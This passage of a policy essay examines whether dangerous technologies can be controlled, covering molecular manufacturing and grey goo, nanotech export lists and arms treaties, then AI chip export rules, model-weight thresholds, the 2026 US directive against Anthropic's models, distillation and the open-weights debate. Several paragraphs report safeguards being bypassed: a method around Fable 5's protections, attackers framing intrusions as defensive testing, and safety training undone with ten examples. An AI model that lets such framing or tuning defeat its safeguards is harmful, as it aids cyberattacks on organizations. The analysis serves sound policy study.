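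The ribosome shows that a programmable molecular builder is possible, though it makes only proteins. Smalley's objection is much stronger against a universal assembler that could make almost anything. Neither man had an experiment that could settle the dispute, and the US National Research Council concluded in a 2006 review that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurately such machines might work, or what they could make.

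Experiments since then have achieved parts of what Drexler described. IBM researchers had already spelled out their company's name in 1990 by moving 35 xenon atoms with the tip of a microscope, and chemists have since used such tips to make and break single bonds. Other researchers build with DNA. Early DNA machines needed someone to intervene at every step, but by 2004, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, a Purdue University researcher had made one that could cut up RNA molecules one after another without help. In 2011 a group at New York University got small DNA structures to make copies, and then copies of those copies, but the researchers had to supply specially made strands and change the temperature at each step.

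Drexler told the website Nanotechnology Now that protein and DNA engineering are laying the groundwork for molecular manufacturing. But no laboratory has publicly shown an assembler that can copy itself, and Schoernig and Sauer still describe placing individual atoms in a designed structure as the field's ultimate goal.

### How 68 billion copies would come about

An assembler that could build other things could presumably build another assembler. Drexler estimated that a complete self-copying machine, with its tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and then assumed a billion to be safe. If it placed a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings:

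2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

A single machine whose copies did not copy themselves would have made only 36 in that time.

If the machines were mostly carbon, all 68 billion would weigh about 1.4 milligrams. Thirty more doublings would take a little over eight hours and multiply that by a billion, to about one and a half tonnes. This growth explains Drexler's statement that the copies would weigh a ton in less than a day.

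Drexler noted that bacteria in good conditions copy themselves about as fast as the machines he imagined. Their numbers stay limited because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. His machines floated in a bottle of prepared chemicals, and they too would stop multiplying when the chemicals ran out. To cause a catastrophe, they would have to find materials and energy outdoors and survive there. Drexler thought that machines able to do this were possible and could destroy life on Earth, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". The arithmetic gives the speed of growth while supplies last, but it is not evidence that anyone could design a machine able to get its own materials and energy outdoors.

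### Factories, and Gubrud's arms race

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another researcher on molecular manufacturing, argued that nobody would need such free-living machines. A factory could hold many specialized tools in fixed positions, each making small parts that other tools joined into larger ones. Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) compares a tool removed from such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. A factory could still make the parts for another factory, so production could grow exponentially, but none of the machines could operate outside a factory.

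Phoenix and Drexler thought governments should still prohibit dangerous self-copying machines. But they considered these machines hard to build and of little use, and were more worried about what armies would make in the factories. Jacobstein accepts that skilled terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, build free-living machines, but points out that natural bacteria and viruses are already available and easier to misuse. Biology is therefore a much easier way to get a self-copying weapon, and the Australia Group already controls many of the ingredients.

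Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had made the military argument at greater length in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, starting from the same doubling. If two rivals have equal technology, the one that starts its build-up a generation of machines later will have half as many weapons. With Drexler's 1,000-second cycle, a one-hour delay would leave it with about a twelfth as many. Each government would therefore be under great pressure to start first, and whichever was ahead might want to attack before its lead disappeared.

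The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the number of factories doubles every 17 minutes. If a factory took a month to make another, starting an hour late would leave a country with only about a tenth of 1 percent fewer factories, and diplomats would have time to act. *Nanotechnology and International Security* itself predicts that early systems would be slower and would need special materials and facilities such as vats of fluid. New weapons also need design and testing, which took much of the time in the fighter programmes that Gilli and Gilli studied and would not speed up at the rate the factories multiply.

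Part of Gubrud's case does not depend on assemblers. An arms industry fully automated by artificial intelligence could also reproduce itself, though more slowly, and governments could expand it without recruiting or persuading workers. On this view, a similar arms race could happen even if Smalley was completely right about the chemistry.

### What existing control lists cover

Export control lists seldom mention nanotechnology by name. In American University's *The Applications and Implications of Nanotechnology*, the graduate student Nicholas Winstead reports that the political scientists Anne Clunan and Kirsten Rodine-Hardy found no nanotechnology products in the Australia Group's technology annex and only two on the Wassenaar list. Those two were strips of magnetic alloy with nanometre-sized crystals and machines that stamp nanoscale patterns.

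The count understates coverage, because a product can need a licence under an entry that doesn't contain the word "nano". Wassenaar's entry for carbon fibres, for example, sets thresholds for stiffness and strength relative to weight. For a fibre of ordinary density, the strength threshold is about 4.7 gigapascals, around ten times the strength of structural steel. A yarn spun from carbon nanotubes (hollow carbon cylinders about a nanometre wide) would need a licence if it exceeded both thresholds, like any other carbon fibre.

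Other entries set limits on particle size. The US munitions list includes an iron oxide powder with an average particle size of 3 nanometres or less, which manufacturers add to rocket propellant to change how fast it burns. The missile regime's annex lists round-grained aluminium powder below 200 micrometres, with no minimum size, but the powder must be at least 97 percent aluminium by weight. Grains of 50 nanometres would probably fail that test because so much of each grain is oxide. The drafters evidently had coarser powder in mind and may have excluded the finest grades by accident.

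In biology, the controls mostly apply to what a nanoparticle carries. Ricin is on the Australia Group's list whether it is loose or inside a nanoparticle. An empty carrier usually isn't listed, so a company that sells one to a drug laboratory has no reason to apply for a licence. But if the company knows the buyer wants it for a biological weapon, the catch-all control applies.

A category defined by size alone would be far worse than these imperfect entries. Jacobstein notes that "most of chemistry would qualify" as technology below 100 nanometres. A water molecule is about 0.4 nanometres across, and a strand of DNA is 2 nanometres wide. Modern computer chips contain billions of parts below the limit, and so do car tyres, because manufacturers strengthen the rubber with carbon particles typically tens of nanometres across. The upper limit is also a convention, since nothing in physics changes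 suddenly at 100 nanometres. A rule based on it could require a licence for a 99-nanometre particle but not for a nearly identical 101-nanometre one.

Much nanoscience also falls under the exemption for fundamental research. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist known for making wires a few nanometres thick, became the most prominent American scientist prosecuted over links with China. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to investigators about a Chinese recruitment programme and of tax and bank-reporting offences. None of the charges was for exporting nanotechnology. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, and he brought decades of know-how that no list of materials covers.

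### Rules for the whole field

Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, proposed the broadest controls. Howard, who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, was responding to a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy feared that small groups would one day need only knowledge to cause mass destruction, and he wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. Howard sketched two versions of an "inner space treaty", where "inner space" means the space inside matter.

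One version adapts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. States would use nanotechnology only for peaceful purposes and would not develop, test or deploy nanotechnological weapons. They would supervise private companies, pay for damage their products caused in other countries, and open all nanotechnological facilities to inspectors from other member states. The other version would ban engineering at the nanoscale altogether and leave the atomic world as a kind of wilderness. Howard acknowledged that the reasoning behind this ban would also apply to nuclear power and research.

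The analogy fits badly when it comes to inspections. The original treaty's inspection article covers stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and no such stations existed in 1967. Howard's version would cover every nanotechnology laboratory and factory on Earth, including chip plants and most chemistry departments if the treaty defined nanotechnology by size. Howard conceded that the number and variety of facilities would be vastly greater than in space, and left open how inspectors could protect commercial secrets or tell defensive work from offensive.

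The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that Drexler co-founded, preferred self-regulation. Its guidelines began at a 1999 workshop in Monterey and were modelled on the rules American biologists adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Jacobstein reports that many privately funded laboratories kept submitting their plans for review under the biologists' rules although they did not have to. The Foresight guidelines recommend against any self-copying machine that could evolve or use living things as raw material. They also suggest designs with built-in limits, such as a machine that stores no instructions and has to receive them in encrypted form, or one that needs a substance not found in nature.

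Such limits are a sensible precaution against accidents but a weak one against sabotage, because someone who wants a dangerous machine can leave them out. Jacobstein would therefore add monitoring and countermeasures. But the guidelines warn against restrictive treaties, on the grounds that countries that obeyed them would fall behind those that did not. The guidelines also point out that governments can partly control nuclear technology by limiting access to uranium and plutonium, whereas molecular manufacturing could use carbon, which is everywhere.

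### Rules for particular weapons

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, worked on what he called preventive arms control, in which governments limit a weapon before armies acquire it. In Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, he recommended limits in seven areas:

- a ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 centimetres
- a ban on small arms and ammunition that contain no metal, and on missiles shorter than 20 to 50 centimetres
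- a ten-year moratorium on implants and other changes to the body without a medical purpose
- a ban on armed vehicles and aircraft without crews or, failing that, a rule that a human must decide when to fire
- a ban, with very few exceptions, on mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres
- a ban on weapons in space
- stronger treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

None of these limits is in nanometres, because Altmann proposed restricting weapons that nanotechnology might make possible, not the science itself. He also chose sizes that inspectors could check by eye when visiting bases, test ranges and factories. He advised against limits on small guidance systems because inspectors would have to look inside each weapon.

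Altmann's list meets the conditions for control better than Howard's treaty does, because an inspector can recognize a pistol or a small robot. But the list would now need more civilian exceptions. In 2005 Altmann saw little civilian need for independent sensors below the size limit, and exempted a few devices, such as a camera that patients swallow. People now carry wireless earphones and luggage trackers small enough to fall under the ban.

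Armies have also gone ahead without a treaty. By 2013 British soldiers in Afghanistan were flying a reconnaissance helicopter about 10 centimetres long. Altmann's proposed ban on crewless armed systems would have required the United States to take the missiles off its Predator drones, but Schoernig and Sauer estimate that around 40 countries had armed drones by the early 2020s. They describe Altmann's book as still the most important on the subject, and report that no government has seriously tried to regulate military nanotechnology.

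The British non-profit Article 36 made a more modest proposal in *Nanoweapons* (2017). It asked members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to include nanomaterials explicitly in their legal reviews of new weapons and to share their interpretations. Article 36 of the first protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which the group is named, requires states to carry out these reviews. Existing law already covers a good deal. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban known poisons and germs at any particle size, as well as nanoscale devices designed to deliver them. Other agreements ban blinding lasers and weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect.

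This law has gaps. According to Winstead's article for American University, the Chemical Weapons Convention would probably not cover a nanoweapon that attacked machinery but did not harm people. Article 36 adds that many treaties rely on weights, calibres and quantities, so a lighter weapon with the same effect could fall outside them. Reviews alone would not close these gaps, because each government judges its own weapons, many do not carry out reviews properly, and scientists still lack agreed ways to measure how nanomaterials harm the body. The proposal would require little of governments, which makes it easier to adopt but also limits what it could prevent.

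### The four conditions

The table applies the conditions for control to the different things that people have proposed to regulate.

| What a rule would control | Can officials define it? | Do few parties hold it? | Can anyone detect it? | Would the holders agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything below 100 nanometres | Yes, but it includes most of chemistry | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Particular materials and tools | Yes, by performance | Sometimes | Partly, through licences and laboratory tests | Partly, through existing regimes |
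| Metal-free guns and very small missiles | Yes | Perhaps | By visual inspection, if states admit inspectors | Untested |
| Small robots and drones | Yes, by size | No longer | Partly | Unlikely now |
| Molecular manufacturing | Only by function | Nobody holds it yet | Early factories, perhaps | Unknown |

Molecular manufacturing would make the second condition unusually hard to meet. Unlike a centrifuge, an exported factory could make another factory. The buyer could soon have as many as it wanted, and so could the buyer's customers, so one careless export could permanently end the suppliers' control.

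Foresight's design limits could support export-style controls, though its guidelines present them mainly as safety measures. If every factory needed encrypted instructions or an artificial ingredient from a few suppliers, those suppliers could refuse to provide them, much as uranium suppliers can refuse to provide uranium. This would work only until someone built a factory that needed neither, and a capable state would have strong reason to try.

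Gubrud proposed that treaty members let one another monitor their territory for preparations to make weapons in very large numbers. Inspectors could not see a single assembler, but they might detect the energy, raw materials and buildings needed for a large arsenal. By his reasoning, though, monitoring could give very little warning once the technology matured.

### Too early, or too late

Many scientists would object that there is no point in controlling a machine that nobody has built and that may be impossible. Officials cannot set a performance threshold for it, and a broad rule would burden chemists whose work is unrelated. The history of the idea supports this objection. A treaty negotiated in 1990 would probably have targeted Drexler's free-living machines, but in 2004 Drexler himself was arguing that manufacturers would not need them.

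Howard replied that by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late to control it. An article on Nanotechnology Now adds that a strategy must be ready before molecular manufacturing arrives, because nobody knows when that will be and negotiations are slow. Gubrud also thought governments would agree on monitoring much more easily in peacetime than after an arms race had begun.

Drones are a useful test because governments wrote export rules for them too early and then missed the chance to limit their use. When the Missile Technology Control Regime was founded in 1987, few countries had capable drones, and its rules treated them as carriers of weapons of mass destruction, a role that never became their main use. According to Schoernig and Sauer, the early rules then held back American exports while China, outside the regime, sold its own drones worldwide, and Turkey built an industry after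 failing to buy American models. Governments agreed no limits on the use of armed drones while only a few countries had them, and such limits would be much harder to negotiate now.

An early rule is less likely to go wrong if it forbids a harmful function rather than a particular design. Phoenix and Drexler, Freitas and Merkle, and the Foresight guidelines all oppose building machines that could copy themselves freely in the natural environment. A government could adopt that prohibition today without licensing chemists or guessing whether the first such machine will use diamond, protein or DNA. But the prohibition would not address the arms race Gubrud describes, because the factories that made the weapons would still be legal.

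## AI: chips, model weights, outputs and algorithms as controlled items

Molecular manufacturing does not yet have a product that officials could license, but AI has several. A company that builds a large language model buys specialized chips, runs a learning algorithm on them, stores the result as model weights (the numbers the model has learned), and sells the model's answers to customers. Governments have tried to control all four at one time or another. Chips have to be manufactured and shipped, while weights, answers and algorithms are information that anyone who has it can copy.

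### Chips

Chips come closest to meeting the conditions that make plutonium controllable. Officials can define them by performance, and few companies can make the best ones. American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, which AI companies have used widely since 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. In October 2023, the US government set the main threshold for export controls at 4,800.

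The United States began restricting sales of such chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly since. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed them by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what it shipped to American users, and the buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

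In November 2026 the government tightened the rules again, this time to deal with chip rental. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can often rent time on one in a Malaysian data centre. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

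The new rule took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts that at about 750 H100s. Splitting the work between connected sites does not avoid the limit. If a data centre will not give enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew. With some exceptions, exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

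Chips are much harder to track than plutonium, because no inspector counts them after delivery. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. The estimate may cover a longer period than the court case, and it may be wrong, but even a tenth of it would be many times what that network smuggled.

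*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities. The November rule addresses renting mainly by requiring exporters to ask more questions.

Restrictions also encourage substitutes. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, used H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that developers copied China-linked language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub more often around major American policy changes. The increase averaged 0.143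 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. After 2022, Chinese researchers also paid more attention to working with less computing power. But ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first controls and would have drawn Chinese developers to language models anyway, so the timing is weak evidence that the controls caused the change.

Chinese laboratories still want American chips. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If DePue is right, the controls have serious gaps, but the companies' use of these chips also suggests that Chinese substitutes are not yet good enough.

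Chip controls rest on the idea that developers improve models mainly by training them with more computing power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the controls would be useless if better algorithms or more data became the main way to improve models. That goes too far, because a company also needs chips to run a finished model, especially to run thousands of copies at once.

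### Weights and the 10²⁶ line

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended its export controls on chips to model weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe the new list entry, 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt, as published information generally is. The same rule sorted countries into three tiers, giving close allies unrestricted access to chips and limiting access for most others.

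The Trump administration dropped the policy before its main obligations took effect. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the rule. They formally removed it, including the entry on weights, only in November 2026, as part of the new rule on remote access.

A developer could estimate which side of the line a model fell on with a rule of thumb. A model reads its training text in short pieces called tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives:

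operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the entry would not have covered this model even if its developer had kept the weights secret. The developer would have had to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates models rather than exports, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, so this model would count as high-impact under the Act.

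The limit on rented chips is much stricter. At 40 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they would need nearly four years to train this model.

Officials can specify a number of training operations precisely, but that number is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. One with 2.8 trillion parameters that used 100 billion of them at a time would need only 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same text. Better training methods also produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Outsiders also cannot easily check the figure, because a finished model contains no record of how long its training took.

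A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers is the only party holding them, and it has strong commercial reasons to guard them. But at two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Protection depends mostly on the developer's own security, because a licence requirement would not stop a thief, just as secrecy rules did not stop A. Q. Khan from taking centrifuge designs out of the Netherlands.

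### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government controlled two AI models without an entry on a control list. The American company Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They shared one underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners to use in defending their systems.

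On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

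The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other models could find too. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight of the other models it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. This was the company's own test of its own product, but if it was accurate, many parties already had the ability that had alarmed officials, and keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 would not have denied it to them.

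Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex. Four days later he withdrew all the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and approved organizations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government more access to future models before their release.

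### Control by letter instead of by list

Lutnick's letter was a catch-all control addressed to a single company. Officials had already used this power to block chip sales to China, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had pointed out that they could also use it on AI models. In June, officials treated remote use of a model as an export for the first time.

The legal basis for that was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three government opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought officials lacked this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares ordinary software with remote use of a model, where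 the user sees answers but never the weights or source code. American rules do not treat giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

The best argument for a letter is its speed. If a company releases something dangerous, officials cannot wait for a new entry on the control list. Wassenaar's members took four years to repair their definition of intrusion software, while Lutnick's letter took both models offline within hours.

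But a list also tells companies in advance what they may not export. The letter applied to one company and set no technical threshold, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government has no standard way to assess such a model and no proportionate remedy when it finds a problem. As a compromise, Mayer Brown suggests that once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, they could publish a threshold in an existing holding category in the export rules, so that every developer would know whether its models were covered.

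A model that runs only on its developer's servers meets most of the conditions for control well, because officials can identify it by name and the one company that holds it can switch it off. But that company could not tell foreign spies from harmless users, so a restriction meant for foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown.

The shutdown also gave American allies a reason to look for other suppliers. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be shut off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the case to satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States would deny access to GPS helped persuade Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou.

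### When an answer is controlled information

American export law can also apply to a single chatbot answer. Technical data is controlled according to what it can be used for, so a missile guidance design may need a licence whether an engineer or a chatbot produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, an American policy group. With help from an expert who used to classify items for the State Department, the institute put straightforward questions to models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show that the information would be useful to a weapon designer.

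Many of a model's answers fall under the exemption for published information, because models learn largely from public text. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and a private reply to one user is not a publication. The article argues that the developer would usually be the exporter. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked its model.

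No company could properly check every chatbot answer for controlled information. If a user asked for help with a radar amplifier, an expert might need hours to compare the reply with the control list, and more time to find out whether the details were already public, but a chatbot has to reply in seconds. The licence requirement would also depend on the user's nationality and location, and the user can lie about both. If the developer blocked everything that might be controlled, it would have to refuse to help with much of aerospace, electronics and advanced manufacturing, and users could turn to a Chinese model instead.

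The same law hinders safety testing. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that when testers get a model to describe how to weaponize a germ, showing the result to a British colleague may be an export. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorization for such tests. Bloomfield and colleagues also see some benefit in the law, because a developer that might be liable for dangerous answers has a reason to look for them before release.

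A model's answers can also be valuable in bulk. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each reply had 1,000 tokens, that would be 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 percent of the training text in the earlier example. That is far too little to train a large model from scratch, but it could teach useful skills to a model already trained on other text.

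Export licensing is badly suited to distillation because each answer may be harmless, and an officer could read a thousand of them without finding anything on the control list. The developer is better placed to notice distillation because it can see that many accounts are asking similar questions. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the complaint, and nobody outside the Chinese companies can easily tell how much of their progress came from the replies and how much from their own researchers.

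### Algorithms and training data

Published algorithms meet almost none of the conditions for control. The Wassenaar rules require that a controlled algorithm be necessary for a listed item's controlled performance. SIPRI observes that basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely meet this test, even if the finished model did. Developers also usually publish them, which exempts them from control. Google's paper on the transformer has been public since 2017, and officials could not tell a military download of it from a student's. Laboratories in dozens of countries use the design.

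Training data are sometimes easier to classify. A large collection of photographs has no obvious military purpose, but drone footage does once someone has labelled the tanks in it. SIPRI notes that arms makers often prepare such data themselves or commission them. This helps officials show that the data, or a model trained on them, were designed for a weapon.

Export controls can also work on an algorithm that one company keeps secret. In August 2020, while the US government was trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok, China restricted exports of technology that recommends content by analysing users' data. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, held the algorithm that buyers wanted and could hardly have sold so large a business in secret, so the restrictions gave China's government a say in the deal. In October 2026, it proposed export bans and licences that would cover more AI technologies.

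Much of what engineers at a leading laboratory know about training models never appears in papers either, and they take this tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs. A government could keep foreigners out of such laboratories, as Lutnick's first letter partly did. But Rozenshtein warns that American companies depend on foreign researchers, including some who would have to fix the safety problems that worried the government.

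Officials also lack an agreed list of military uses to guard against. Existing treaties require them to refuse AI meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but none identifies which conventional military uses are too dangerous. SIPRI suggests that governments state their own positions, for example on fully autonomous weapons, and add list entries for particular products such as facial recognition systems. Both steps would give licensing officers something more specific to assess than "AI".

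### What armies have done with open models

The best-known case of an army using an open American model involves Llama, whose weights Meta released for download. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, who had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama to process intelligence and answer military questions. They added only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence forbade military use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the episode as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce once anyone can download the weights.

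The paper showed that military researchers had the model and wanted to use it, but not that soldiers ever used it or that it worked well. Meta replied that one outdated model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. A rule of thumb puts the training of this version of Llama at under 2 × 10²³ operations, less than 1/500 of the American threshold for controlling weights. The January 2025 rule would therefore not have covered it even without the exemption for published weights.

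The case for keeping American open models from China's army is also weaker now than in 2024, because Chinese companies publish some of the most capable open models. A Chinese officer who wants a model to summarize intelligence reports can download one of those instead.

Keeping weights closed does not stop hostile governments from using a model either. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organizations. The attackers got the model to do this by presenting the work as defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. But Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran on its servers. If the attackers had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, its developer could not have seen how they were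 using it.

### The dispute over open weights

Advocates of restriction emphasize that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after release, and that users can remove its safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers rather than a ban on open release, with developers opening a model only after showing that its risks are manageable.

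Gomes replies that the experiment also worked on a closed model, because its developer let customers train it further. The larger objection is that restrictions push people to places where nobody monitors them. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent, so most countries cannot train a leading model. If they can't download one either, they have to depend on a foreign company's servers or find an informal supplier. Gomes would rather keep weights open and put safeguards into the chips that run them.

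In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models part of this argument mathematically. If a developer withholds a model, other people can still build, steal or distil something equivalent, or wait for a competitor to release it. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per year, λ, of getting an adequate substitute. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

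In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software. It is close to zero for opportunistic attackers, who have few other routes.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Still without one after a year | Still without one after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 39% | 15% |
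| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Almost all | Almost all |

Releasing the weights helps only those who would otherwise still lack a substitute. On these figures, release helps petty criminals most, defenders less, and hostile states least. Because hostile states gain least, the figures weaken the argument for secrecy as a way to slow the strongest adversaries. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how much damage the criminals can do, how well defenders use the model, and how bad an irreversible mistake would be.

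Commey also examines a compromise in which selected defenders get the model before the public does. They gain a head start only if they finish protecting their systems before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. Suppose the public release comes after six months, and defenders also have a constant chance of finishing at any moment, taking six months on average. At Commey's baseline rate for adversaries, the chance of a head start is only about 52 percent.

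The rates are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them. When Commey varied the inputs, each of four release policies was best in some cases. The model is more useful as a guide to what a developer should measure before release than as an argument for either side.

One of those quantities is how far open models trail closed ones, because a good open model is a ready-made substitute. A 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 with the leading closed models on hacking tasks, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

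| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gained full control of code execution, out of 41 flaws in a browser engine | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole attack, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The gap on these tests is large, but the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. An ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the table suggests, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an attacker without special access, the practical difference between Kimi K3 and the closed models was therefore smaller than the difference in ability.

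An American ban on publishing weights would now miss many of the leading open models, because Chinese companies release them with their government's encouragement. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026, Xi Jinping called for more open-source development. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China might restrict future models if, for example, someone used one to attack Chinese interests. A country that relied on Chinese models as insurance against American restrictions would then keep the weights it had downloaded but would not get newer ones.

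## Keeping results secret: when it has worked and what it costs

Scientists can also keep a dangerous result from spreading by not publishing it, much as an AI developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers. This requires no licensing office or control list, and they can do it on the day of the discovery. But secrecy fails if even one other group has the same result and publishes it, as physicists learned in 1939.

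### Uranium, 1939 to 1942

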